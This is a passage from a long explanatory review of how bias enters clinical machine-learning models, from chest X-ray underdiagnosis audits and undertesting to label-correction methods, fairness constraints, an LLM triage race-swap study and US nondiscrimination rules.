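The best-known audit of chest X-ray models is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained networks on each of three large American collections and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They focused on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classifies as healthy.

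In the Boston collection, the only one with data on race and insurance, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. In a collection from a research hospital, the rates were instead highest among men and people over 80, though the result for people over 80 is based on very few images.

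Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise could not explain the differences. Noise would increase both missed disease and false alarms, but the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. They thought the disparities probably came from the data and acknowledged that their labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, might already contain the same bias.

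Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that this last point undermines the audit. Suppose that 100 patients in group B are ill, but radiologists missed 20 of them and labelled them healthy. A model that copies the radiologists detects the other 80, so it has no missed cases when measured against the labels. A better model that detects all 100 has 20 false positives. The audit can therefore rate the biased model above the more accurate one.

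Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that the groups differ in age and health. Among women under 40 in the Californian collection, the share with "no finding" was 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. Among women over 40, it was 7%, 9% and 9%. Differences like these can produce the reported pattern even if every label is correct. An invented example shows how. Suppose 40% of healthy patients and 20% of ill ones have a doubtful image, and all other images are clear. The model can estimate age from the image, and it classifies a patient as healthy if the chance of being healthy is above 50%.

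| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy / ill | 200 / 800 | 500 / 500 |
| Doubtful images, healthy / ill | 80 / 160 | 200 / 100 |
| Chance that a doubtful image is from a healthy patient | 33% | 67% |
| Ill patients the model calls healthy | 0% | 20% |
| Healthy patients the model calls ill | 40% | 0% |

The younger patients have more missed disease and fewer false alarms, the same combination that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. Their argument rules out simple noise as the cause, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a bias against any group. A hospital might still want to raise the 50% cut-off for younger patients, so that the model calls fewer of them healthy, since missing a fifth of their disease is harmful whatever the reason.

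Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their reply doesn't show that the models were fair either. One of their two explanations fits the results poorly. If labels miss disease in a group, a sound model judged against them should have more false alarms in that group, but the underserved groups had fewer. Their other explanation, the differences in age and health, is stronger. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also raised the problem of confounding in a separate comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

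In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled the test sets to balance the racial groups and to correct for differences in age and in how common each disease was. This removed only part of the disparities. The rest could come from the labels, the model or an unrecorded difference between the groups. Resampling changes which patients are in the test set, but it doesn't correct any wrong labels.

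Comparing two models on the same patients gives some evidence of how much the model contributes to a skew. *Foundation models* are large networks that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared one with a model trained directly on the Californian collection, which had data on 42,884 patients. The foundation model's internal features differed more by sex and race. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, the foundation model's performance was about 7% to 8% below the average across groups for women on "no finding", and about 11% to 12% below it for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. Errors in the shared labels can't explain why two models differ on the same patients. But the foundation model had also learned from other images, so the extra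 disparity could come from those data rather than its design.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its main model, which learned from X-rays and the accompanying reports without disease labels, with three radiologists. On 666 images labeled by other expert radiologists, the model was about as accurate overall as the three radiologists, but its differences in missed disease by sex, age and race were larger. The radiologists read the same images, so disease can't simply be impossible to see in some groups. The sample is small, though. Black patients supply about 5% of the whole collection, and at that rate the test would include only about 36 of their images.

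These studies show that chest X-ray models miss recorded disease at different rates in different groups, and that differences in age and illness explain part of the gap. It is still unknown how much of the gap comes from disease that doctors missed, because each study checked the models against radiologists' readings of the X-rays or labels extracted from those readings. CT scans of a random sample of patients in each group would give a much better answer.

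Some researchers look for the source inside the network instead. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models trained to detect disease also encode age, race and sex, so another program can recover them from the network's internal features. Glocker and colleagues caution that a network can encode race without using it, because its last layer may combine those features in a way that ignores race. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore checks whether the disparity between groups rises and falls with the strength of the encoding. If it does, the model probably uses the information. This doesn't show that using it is a mistake, since a good model of Alzheimer's disease would use age.

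### Evidence that can identify the source

An independent measure of health can help distinguish a healthier group from a neglected one. It needn't be perfect if its mistakes are unrelated to those in the records. Suppose the records of 1,000 patients in group B list 50 people with a disease, a survey finds 60, and 30 people are on both lists. Half of the survey's cases are on record, so the records probably contain about half of all cases, and the true number is about 50 / 0.5 = 100. This estimate will be too low if the same people tend to be missing from both lists. If that raised the overlap to 45, for example, the records would seem to contain 75% of cases, and the estimate would fall to 67. Surveys that rely on what a doctor has told the patient are likely to have this problem.

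Near-random differences in who gets tested can also help show the source of a skew. Suppose that one emergency team tests 10% of its group B patients and finds disease in 3% of all its group B patients, while another tests 20% and finds disease in 4%. If chance decides which team is on duty, the two teams' patients are alike, so the extra tests found disease in 1 in 10 of the additional people tested. If the same comparison in group A gives 1 in 50, the tests that doctors hold back are more likely to find disease in group B. This result applies only to patients whose testing depends on the team, and it assumes that the teams don't also differ in how they treat people.

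The third method is to retrain the model with only the label changed, which was the most convincing part of the cost audit. By itself, this shows only that the two labels rank patients differently. Researchers still need a reason to think that one label is closer to the truth.

The main audits vary a great deal in how independent their yardsticks were.

| Audit | What the researchers examined | Yardstick | What the yardstick can miss |
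|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Scores that predict cost | Chronic conditions, laboratory results, blood pressure | Illness that nobody coded or measured |
| Mullainathan and Obermeyer | Decisions to test for heart attacks | Later heart events; chance differences between shifts | Blockages that caused no event |
| Schubert and colleagues | ECG models trained on tested patients | Heart events and deaths in untested patients | The cause of a death |
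| Martin and colleagues | Pulse oximeters | Oxygen in arterial blood | Errors in people less ill than those in intensive care |
| Pierson and colleagues | Radiologists' grades of knee arthritis | Pain that patients reported | Differences in how people rate pain |
| Zink, Luan and Chen | Diagnoses in medical records | Conditions that patients reported | Illness the patient doesn't know about |
| Daneshjou and colleagues | Skin cancer models | Biopsies | Cancers that nobody biopsied |
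| Kamran and colleagues | Warnings of sepsis | Time of the first treatment | Sepsis that nobody suspected |
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | Chest X-ray models | None apart from the recorded label | Disease missing from the radiologist's report |
| Yang and colleagues | A chest X-ray foundation model | Expert labels and three other radiologists | Disease that radiologists in general overlook |

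The arterial blood samples come closest to measuring the truth directly. The audits of cost and of heart attack testing used weaker measures but combined several kinds of evidence, so one shared error is less likely to explain their results.

### When the audit sees only some of the labels

Selective testing can distort an audit even if the model has learned nothing wrong. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and then hid some patients' labels under different rules. The table shows how well the model seemed to perform when they used only the remaining labels.

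| Whose labels are visible | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who are ill | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.84 | 75% | 75% | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 63% | 63% | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 85% | 85% | Correct |
| All healthy patients, half of the ill | 0.84 | 75% | 61% | Model seems to overestimate risk |
| All ill patients, half of the healthy | 0.84 | 75% | 86% | Model seems to underestimate risk |

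If testing depends on the features, the AUC and sensitivity are misleading but calibration is correct. If testing depends on the illness itself, calibration is misleading but the AUC and sensitivity are correct. In real hospitals, testing usually depends on both.

Differences in which patients doctors test can distort comparisons between groups. If doctors test mainly the doubtful cases in group A and mainly the clear-cut ones in group B, an audit could find an AUC of 0.68 in group A and 0.91 in group B for a model that works equally well in both.

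Corbin and colleagues recovered the correct figures by weighting each visible patient by 1 divided by the chance that the patient's label would be visible. They knew that chance in the simulation, but a hospital has to estimate it and will get it wrong if doctors rely on signs that nobody records.

For models already in use, they propose creating the random variation on purpose. They trained three models on Stanford records to predict whether a blood test would be abnormal, so that an alert could advise doctors to skip tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the alerts, the easy cases disappear from later data. In a simulation, this made the AUC look up to 20% lower than it was, which might persuade a hospital to abandon a model that works. Withholding 5% of the alerts at random and counting each of those patients 20 times gave the correct AUC. The estimate becomes less precise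 as the share of withheld alerts shrinks, because each of those patients then has to represent more of the others.

Withholding advice to skip a blood test does a patient little harm. But a patient could die if a hospital withholds a sepsis warning, so a hospital auditing that kind of model would do better to add tests for a random sample of the patients with low scores.

### Errors in recorded race

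An audit also needs accurate records of who belongs to which group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the race people report can vary with age, social position and how long they have lived in a society. In the data behind the first kidney formula, staff had assigned ethnicity by skin colour, which is also a weakness. Skin colour is itself hard to record. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the Fitzpatrick scale, which many dermatology audits use, was not designed as a general scale of skin tone.

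Random errors in recorded group membership usually make a difference between groups look smaller. Suppose a model misses 20% of 4,000 ill patients in group A and 30% of 1,000 in group B. If the records assign 200 of group B's patients to group A and 100 of group A's to group B, the apparent miss rates are 20.5% and 28.9%, and the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 8.4.

The errors are more serious if they depend on how much care people get. Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients in group B see doctors regularly and the model misses 20% of them, while it misses 40% of the other half. If race is on file for all the regular patients but only half of the others, the audit finds a miss rate of 27% in group B instead of 30%, because the patients it leaves out all come from the half that the model misses more often.

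### Looking for clues in features and training records

Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, argue that audits should examine how each feature behaves in each group, as well as comparing overall error rates. They predicted who would go to hospital in 2017 from the 2016 records of 112,872 patients of Dutch general practices, 16.2% of whom had a non-Western migration background. Data on income and wealth came from national statistics. The statistics office classified people born in the Netherlands by a parent's country of birth, so the non-Western group includes both recent immigrants and people who have lived in the Netherlands all their lives.

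The model missed 33.3% of hospital stays among Dutch patients and 34.9% among non-Western patients. Only about 420 non-Western patients in the test data would have gone to hospital, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. In a second model, which used prescriptions instead of diagnoses, Parsons and colleagues found less disparity on a measure that also counts false alarms, but the difference in missed cases was about the same (38.4% and 40.2%).

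The features differed more between the groups. Non-Western patients were less likely to have a cancer diagnosis on record (2.6% compared with 5.6%), but a recorded diagnosis raised their predicted risk of a hospital stay by more. Parsons and colleagues suggest that doctors may find these cancers later because participation in screening is lower. The Dutch patients were also nearly four years older on average, which could explain part of the difference in cancer rates. Unstable chronic disease was also less common in the records of non-Western patients, but Parsons and colleagues point out that a missing code means either that the patient didn't have the disease or that it wasn't registered.

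A feature-level audit can show researchers where to look, but it leaves the same two explanations open. A good next step would be to link these records to a cancer registry that includes the stage at diagnosis, which could show whether doctors had found the cancers late. Both models were also weak, with only about one in five flagged patients going to hospital, so the details of how they used each feature may not be reliable.

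Another approach searches for the wrong labels directly. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, estimate how each training record affects a model's mistakes. For training record j and a misclassified test record k, the influence is approximately

influence = −(gradient of the error on k) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the error on j)

A gradient measures how the error changes as the model's weights change, and H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. A high positive score means that counting record j more heavily in training would make the mistake on record k worse, so record j may have the wrong label.

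To test this, Jørgensen and colleagues took images of handwritten fours and nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. One score cut-off caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. They then took chest X-rays that showed fluid around the lungs and relabelled 20% of them as healthy. The wrong labels again tended to have higher scores, but they were less clearly separated from the correct ones.

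The errors in both tests were random, whereas doctors' errors follow patterns. More importantly, the method starts from mistakes on test records, so those records need correct labels. If doctors have missed the same disease in the training and test patients, a model that repeats their omissions will match the test labels, and the method will find no mistakes to trace.

### What systematic reviews can count

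Reviews show that differences between groups are common. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that chest X-ray studies have repeatedly found unequal sensitivity and missed disease, and that dataset checks have found wrong labels and unbalanced groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of American imaging studies, emphasises the shortage of minority patients in training and test data.

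A count of such differences doesn't show how often algorithms widen or narrow disparities in care. Suppose that doctors working alone miss 20% of cases of a disease in group A and 40% in group B, and that with a model they miss 10% and 20%. An audit of the model would show a difference of 10 percentage points, even though the model had halved the difference from 20 points. To find out whether a model widens a disparity, researchers have to compare care with and without the model.

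Few of the audits described so far compared clinicians with and without the model. The experiment with photographs of skin disease is an exception. In it, AI suggestions widened the gap in general doctors' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. Yang and colleagues compared a model with radiologists, but not radiologists with and without the model. Of the 63 measures that Matos and colleagues found, only one concerned clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm.

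### One changed word in a language model

Language models make the source of a skew even harder to trace, because they learn from far more than medical records. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) gave five of them 120 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Each case came in several versions that differed only in the word for the patient's race. The models assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

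When a model answered alone, replacing "White" with "Black" changed the triage level it assigned in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Most of the changes gave the Black patient a more urgent level. For Llama, for example, 99 changes were to a more urgent level and 11 to a less urgent one.

Wang and colleagues then put five copies of the same model in a team. The copies answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and produced a joint decision. The researchers tried four arrangements of who could read whose answers. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the teams rated the Black version more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. This is equivalent to a net shift of one level for 2 to 7 patients in every 100.

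An ordinary audit would have missed this gap. The teams were about equally accurate for Black and White versions when compared with the recorded triage level. In a separate run where the models gave reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for diverging decisions mentioned race. Removing race from the inputs to the final decision barely changed the gap, because the models' earlier answers already reflected race. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks like a neutral consensus on its own.

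Because nothing else in the text differs, the experiment shows that the word itself changes the decision. This is stronger evidence about the model's behaviour than any comparison between real groups of patients can give, but it doesn't show where the model learned the response. The model may have learned it from medical text that describes Black patients as having a higher risk of some diseases, or from other text that links race and emergencies in ways that have nothing to do with medicine. Later training, in which developers often reward answers that people prefer, may also have taught the model to avoid appearing to neglect Black patients.

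The models tended to rate Black patients as more urgent. This is weak evidence that they weren't simply reproducing past neglect, which would be expected to lower the ratings. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical data, changed its answer in 8.1% of readings, well within the range of the general models, so extra medical training doesn't seem necessary for the effect. Neither finding rules out clinical data as a source, since the general models were probably trained on a good deal of medical text too.

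The experiment also can't show which version got the better triage level. The standard for comparison was the level recorded for the real patient. If staff had underestimated how urgent some Black patients' cases were, a model that assigned them a more urgent level could be correcting that mistake. Wang and colleagues object to the difference in either case, because care then depends on a label instead of the patient's needs.

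Finding the source would take an experiment like changing the cost model's label. Researchers could run the paired cases on a model before and after its later training, or train two small models that differ only in whether their data include clinical text. If the gap appeared only after the later training, better medical records would not remove it.

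## Which repairs work

A hospital can collect different data, choose another label, model how its doctors produced the data, or put limits on the predictions. Each repair removes only the kind of error it addresses, so better records remove only the errors that came from the records.

| What the hospital changes | Skew this can remove | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The data it collects | Too few patients from a group, inaccurate instruments, missing tests | The new records avoid the step that caused the error |
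| The label | A stand-in, such as cost, that means different things in different groups | The records contain an outcome closer to the patients' real condition |
| The model of how the data arose | Undertesting and late diagnosis | The analysts know roughly how doctors decide whom to test |
| The predictions, during or after training | Some kinds of wrong label, or risks that are too low for a whole group | The groups are alike in ways the records can't confirm, or the hospital has a sample of correct labels |

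Collecting new data and changing the label are the repairs with the best evidence. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same risk score, and replacing cost with a label that included health cut that excess illness by 84%. Adding patients' own reports nearly closed the gaps between groups in a diabetes model's sensitivity. But new data cost money, and changing the label requires that a better one exist. The other repairs are cheaper because analysts can apply them to existing records, but they depend on assumptions about what those records lack.

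### Estimating results for untested patients

Chang and Wiens designed a repair for records that count untested patients as healthy. It uses expectation-maximization, a general technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses, and has five steps:

1. Train a disease model on tested patients only. Call its prediction f.
2. Train a second model to predict t, the chance that doctors test a patient with these features from this group. This model stays fixed from here on.
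3. Give each patient a provisional label, Q. For a tested patient, Q is the test result (1 or 0). For an untested patient, Q is the current prediction f, say 0.2.
4. Refit the disease model so that the sum of L(Q, f) + Q × L(Y, f × t) over all patients is as small as possible.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

L is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a label and a prediction. Y is the recorded label, which is 0 for every untested patient. The first term keeps f close to the provisional label. The second term compares Y with f × t, the chance that a patient is ill and gets tested.

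The second term lowers an untested patient's predicted risk, and lowers it more if doctors usually test similar patients. On its own, it would lower a provisional risk of 20% to about 17% in one round if t is 80%, but would leave it at almost 20% if t is 10%. Chang and Wiens want this effect because the records make often-tested patients look riskier than equally ill patients whom doctors seldom test.

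The formula also counts every positive test twice. If doctors tested everyone and 20% were ill, the method would predict a risk of 33%. The double counting doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, which is what Chang and Wiens set out to improve, but a hospital that needs accurate risk estimates would have to recalibrate the model.

The researchers first tried the method on simulated patients, using 20,000 to train the model and another 20,000 to evaluate it. In the main setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and they tested one group twice as often as the other even though the more frequently tested group had half as much disease. The method's median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients did slightly better (0.815), but its AUC fell as low as 0.623 when the researchers varied how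 the features determined the disease. The new method's AUC never fell below 0.768.

The second test used data from 5,301 real intensive-care patients and a sepsis label. About 90% of the patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded labels as correct. They then hid some of the labels using invented testing rules to simulate undertesting. The method reached a median AUC of 0.620, which is close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels but low for a hospital warning system. Differences between Black and White patients were smaller than with five of the eight alternative methods and larger than with the other three.

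The method assumes that doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the recorded features. If so, a perfect learner trained only on tested patients would already be right, and the method's benefit comes from handling limited data better. If the assumption fails, as it did in the emergency department study of heart attacks, the first step can overestimate the risk of untested patients, and the later steps start from that overestimate. The method also learns nothing about patients whom doctors never test, because the second term has no effect when t is zero.

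### Using the stage at diagnosis to measure delay

If doctors seldom test a group, they find more of its disease at a late stage. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use this pattern to correct the labels with a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes something that moves between states nobody observes directly, and gives the chance of each observable sign in each state.

The states are no disease, early disease and late disease, and patients never return to an earlier state. In each period, a patient without the disease develops it with a probability that depends on the patient's features. Early disease becomes late disease with probability β. If a patient has early disease, doctors test for it with probability b, which depends on the patient's group. A computer then finds the values that make the recorded test histories most likely, summing the probabilities of all the paths each patient's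 disease could have taken.

The stage at diagnosis carries information about b because

share of cases found early = b / (b + (1 − b) × β)

Suppose an undetected early case has a 10% chance of advancing in each period. If doctors test 10% of early cases per period in one group and 5% in another, they find 53% of the first group's cases early and 34% of the second's. The researchers estimate the testing rates from such shares. But the second group's share would be about 36% if doctors tested it as often as the first group and its disease advanced twice as fast. Because the shares alone can't reliably distinguish less testing from faster disease, the researchers assume that the disease advances at the same speed in everyone.

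The repair next replaces the neglected group's testing rate with that of the best-monitored group. For each undiagnosed patient, it calculates the chance that doctors would have made the diagnosis at the higher rate, scales these chances so that they add up to the correct total, and uses them to draw new labels at random. Existing diagnoses stay the same. An ordinary prediction model is then trained on the new labels. This removes the difference between groups, but the new label is still not Y*, because it leaves out any disease that doctors miss even in the best-monitored group.

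The researchers ran 200 simulations of 50,000 patients each, with a fifth of the patients in the neglected group, and checked each model on patients tested at equal rates. In the neglected group, doctors made 34% more diagnoses than the ordinary model predicted. Removing group membership from the model's features reduced this excess only to 30%, while correcting the labels reduced it to 1%.

The correction worked less well when the researchers broke its assumptions. If tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, there were still 20% more diagnoses than predicted. If the disease advanced 30% faster in the neglected group, there were 10% fewer cases than predicted.

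The real example was chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people from UK Biobank, a British research study. Within five years, 3,524 of them were diagnosed, only 735 at an early stage. The odds of getting the relevant urine test in any six months were ten times as high for people with diabetes as for people without it. Women had 0.69 times the odds of men. The odds were higher for people who were not White, at 1.49 times those of White people, which the researchers think may reflect illnesses they didn't account for.

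The reference patient had diabetes, hypertension and heart disease, and was White, male and not from the poorest fifth of areas. (One printed formula sets the three illnesses to zero, but the results fit only the description in the text.) Among people without diabetes, the corrected data contained 55% more cases than an ordinary model predicted, but only 1% more than the corrected model predicted.

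This comparison is partly circular, because the hidden Markov model produced the labels used to score both models. It shows that the second model learned those labels, but not that the labels are right. Earlier British research provides better support. It found that about half of patients with the disease have a diagnosis, which is close to the 58% of cases that the model implies doctors had diagnosed by the end of the five years.

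The correction also reduced the weight of diabetes, which roughly doubled the odds of a kidney diagnosis in the ordinary model but multiplied them by about 1.5 in the corrected one. If the assumptions hold, part of the apparent extra risk came from people with diabetes being tested more.

### Requiring equal sensitivity

A constraint needs only each patient's group, not data about testing. The equal opportunity constraint limits training to rules that have the same sensitivity in every group. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this constraint can make a model more accurate when the labels are biased, although people usually adopt it for fairness and expect to lose some accuracy.

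Suppose group A has 1,500 patients and group B has 500. In each group, half of the patients have alarming signs. Of the patients with these signs, 80% are ill, compared with 20% of the others. Doctors diagnose every ill patient in group A but miss a random half of those in group B. The table counts both missed cases and false alarms as mistakes.

| Whom the model flags | Sensitivity by the record (A / B) | Mistakes by the record | Mistakes in fact |
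|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming signs, group A only | 80% / 0% | 425 | 550 |
| Alarming signs, both groups | 80% / 80% | 475 | 400 |
| Nobody | 0% / 0% | 875 | 1,000 |
| Everybody | 100% / 100% | 1,125 | 1,000 |

Ordinary training picks the rule in the top row, which has the fewest recorded mistakes but flags no one in group B. Only 40% of group B's patients with alarming signs have a diagnosis on record, so flagging them counts as a mistake more often than not. The constraint excludes that rule, and of the rules that remain, the one with the fewest recorded mistakes also makes the fewest actual mistakes.

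This works because the missing diagnoses are a random half. Of group B's ill patients, 80% have alarming signs, and the same is true of those with a recorded diagnosis, so the record gives the correct sensitivity. For wrong labels of this kind, Blum and Stangl's condition for success is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the patients, η is the error rate of the best possible rule, and ν is the share of ill patients in group B whom doctors miss. In the example, the left side is 0.4. If group B makes up no more than a quarter of the patients and the best rule errs for less than a third of them, the condition holds however many cases doctors miss, short of all of them.

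Similar constraints can fail on the same data. One popular version also requires equal false alarm rates, and the correct rule would violate it. Measured against recorded diagnoses, that rule has a false alarm rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, where many of the "false alarms" are undiagnosed patients.

Analysts could instead give each recorded diagnosis in group B three times the normal weight, which raises the group's recorded rate to match group A's. This also leads to the correct rule here. But it fails if enough healthy patients are also missing from group B's records, because the recorded rate can then look normal even when half the diagnoses are missing.

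### How the same constraint can do harm

Blum and Stangl assume that the groups are equally ill, that their illness is equally predictable, and that doctors' omissions are unrelated to the patients' features. Suppose instead that the disease often looks different in group B. Each group has 100 ill patients, and the model flags everyone with typical signs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with typical signs, whom the model flags | 80 | 50 |
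| Sensitivity in fact | 80% | 50% |
| Ill patients with a recorded diagnosis | 100 | 50, all with typical signs |
| Sensitivity by the record | 80% | 100% |

Even with perfect labels, equalizing sensitivity here would mean more false alarms in group B or more missed cases in group A. If group B has 850 patients without typical signs, 50 of them ill, the model could find 30 more cases only by flagging about 510 of these patients at random. Otherwise, it would have to stop flagging 30 of the ill patients in group A, which would hurt them and help nobody in group B.

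Requiring equal sensitivity in both groups can directly harm the neglected group when sensitivity is calculated from the recorded labels. In this example, doctors overlook every case in group B without typical signs, so the model's recorded sensitivity is higher for group B than for group A. One way to equalise the two is to flag only 40 of the 50 group B cases the model had been finding, which lowers its actual sensitivity in group B from 50% to 40%.

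Adjusting the predictions after training can be safer if the hospital has some correct labels. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 5% in group B, and tests of 400 randomly chosen patients from that group find that 10% are ill. Doubling each prediction corrects the average but leaves the patients in the same order, so people whose kind of illness doctors overlook would stay at the bottom of the list. Recalibrating against recorded diagnoses would change nothing if 5% of the group had a recorded diagnosis.

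### Hiding the group from the network

Fair representation learning, another family of methods, is meant to remove information about a patient's group from a neural network's internal features. In a common version, a second network is trained to predict the group from those features, and training adjusts the first network until the predictions fail. Jones and Glocker's proof implies that this can't improve accuracy when the test records come from the same source as the training records. It might still help a model trained on skewed data but used on unskewed data.

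*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tests fair representation learning with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. The researchers skewed the training data for one group by dropping patients, altering images or changing labels, then tested the networks on unaltered data.

The method helped the affected group mainly when the researchers had altered that group's images, and only where a network could easily recognise the group. It helped little when they had changed the labels or dropped patients. Where the group was hard to recognise, accuracy fell substantially in both groups, perhaps because the method could not separate the signs of group membership from those of disease.

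A hospital worried about undertesting therefore has little reason to use the method. However, the experiment treats the original labels as correct, and real bias may be less regular than the bias researchers add. Jones and colleagues also point out that a hospital with an unbiased dataset for testing the method could train on that dataset instead.

### What happens when researchers combine or compare repairs

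In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (August 2026), Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An described a workflow for finding and correcting four problems: unrepresentative samples, proxies, poor data quality and changes over time. They didn't run the corrections for proxies or changes over time. The comparison below is between an ordinary model and one with two additions: weights that adjust the racial mix of the patients, and features that record which facts are missing.

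Both models predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The first dataset covered American hospital stays of people with diabetes, and the second came from the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

| | Diabetes records: ordinary / repaired | Medicare and Medicaid file: ordinary / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 / 0.640 | 0.798 / 0.796 |
| Largest difference between racial groups in the share flagged | 21 / 12 points | 69 / 73 points |
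| Lowest group's sensitivity divided by the highest group's | 0.44 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Average squared error | 0.231 / 0.213 | 0.187 / 0.183 |

On the diabetes records, the repaired model flagged more equal shares of each racial group, but its sensitivity became less equal across the groups. On the Medicare and Medicaid file, neither measure of fairness improved. The claims in that file are synthetic imitations of real ones, so this failure is weak evidence about actual patients. The uncertainty ranges for the fairness measures overlap in both datasets.

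The repaired model's squared error, though lower, was still more than twice what it would have been if every patient had been given the same risk. About 11% of the diabetes patients returned to hospital, and predicting an 11% risk for everyone would have produced an error of 0.099. Training had given equal total weight to the patients who returned and those who did not, which inflates the predicted risks.

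The systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies published up to November 2022, 30 of which reported that their repair had reduced bias. But each of the 35 defined success in its own way, and none tested its repair in clinical use. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

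The review's classification of at least one important study is doubtful. It lists the 2019 cost audit as one of two studies with no observable effect, although changing the label in that audit had removed most of the excess illness. Many of the 35 studies also measured fairness against recorded outcomes, which leave out the patients whom doctors missed.

### Who has to look for the bias

In the United States, organisations that use the models share the duty to address bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, the ban covers discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", including clinical algorithms and AI. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to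 Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* adds that these organisations must take steps to identify and reduce it.

The 2024 rule requires reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Because a skewed label is not an input, a hospital could list every tool that uses race, sex or age and never check whether those tools predict illness rather than spending.

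On October 22, 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. In June 2026, the US health department announced that the ruling concerned gender-identity provisions and that core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). The department also confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. By the department's account, the section on decision support tools still applies to race.

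Enforcement may still become harder. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new final rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, or unequal harm regardless of intent, as a test of discrimination under that law. Most data bias causes this kind of harm. Section 1557 is a separate law, but it takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could weaken it too.

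The government is also loosening its certification rules for health software. It cut 14 criteria and revised seven in October, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). As federal requirements narrow, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, urges hospital leaders to demand more from sellers. He provides a checklist to use before buying a model, sample contract clauses and criteria for keeping race as a feature.

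Research standards are more specific about the data. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should explain why they chose their outcome, how they measured it and whether they measured it consistently across social groups. They should also report the treatments patients received, missing data and performance in important subgroups.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging models, not a reporting checklist. Its questions cover the patients and data sources, the features, the outcome and the analysis. They help a reviewer notice, for example, that some patients had a definitive test while others had only a doctor's opinion.

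STANDING Together, an international project, published 29 recommendations in 2024, 18 on documenting health datasets and 11 on using them. It recommends that dataset creators report which groups are missing or underrepresented, how they recorded traits such as ethnicity, and any known biases. It also recommends that developers who use the dataset report its limits and check how their models perform in groups at risk of harm.

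Denise's hospital group could follow all three by stating that its diabetes label required a blood test and listing how often doctors tested each group of patients. To find out how much diabetes the label missed, the hospitals would still have to test people like her workmate.
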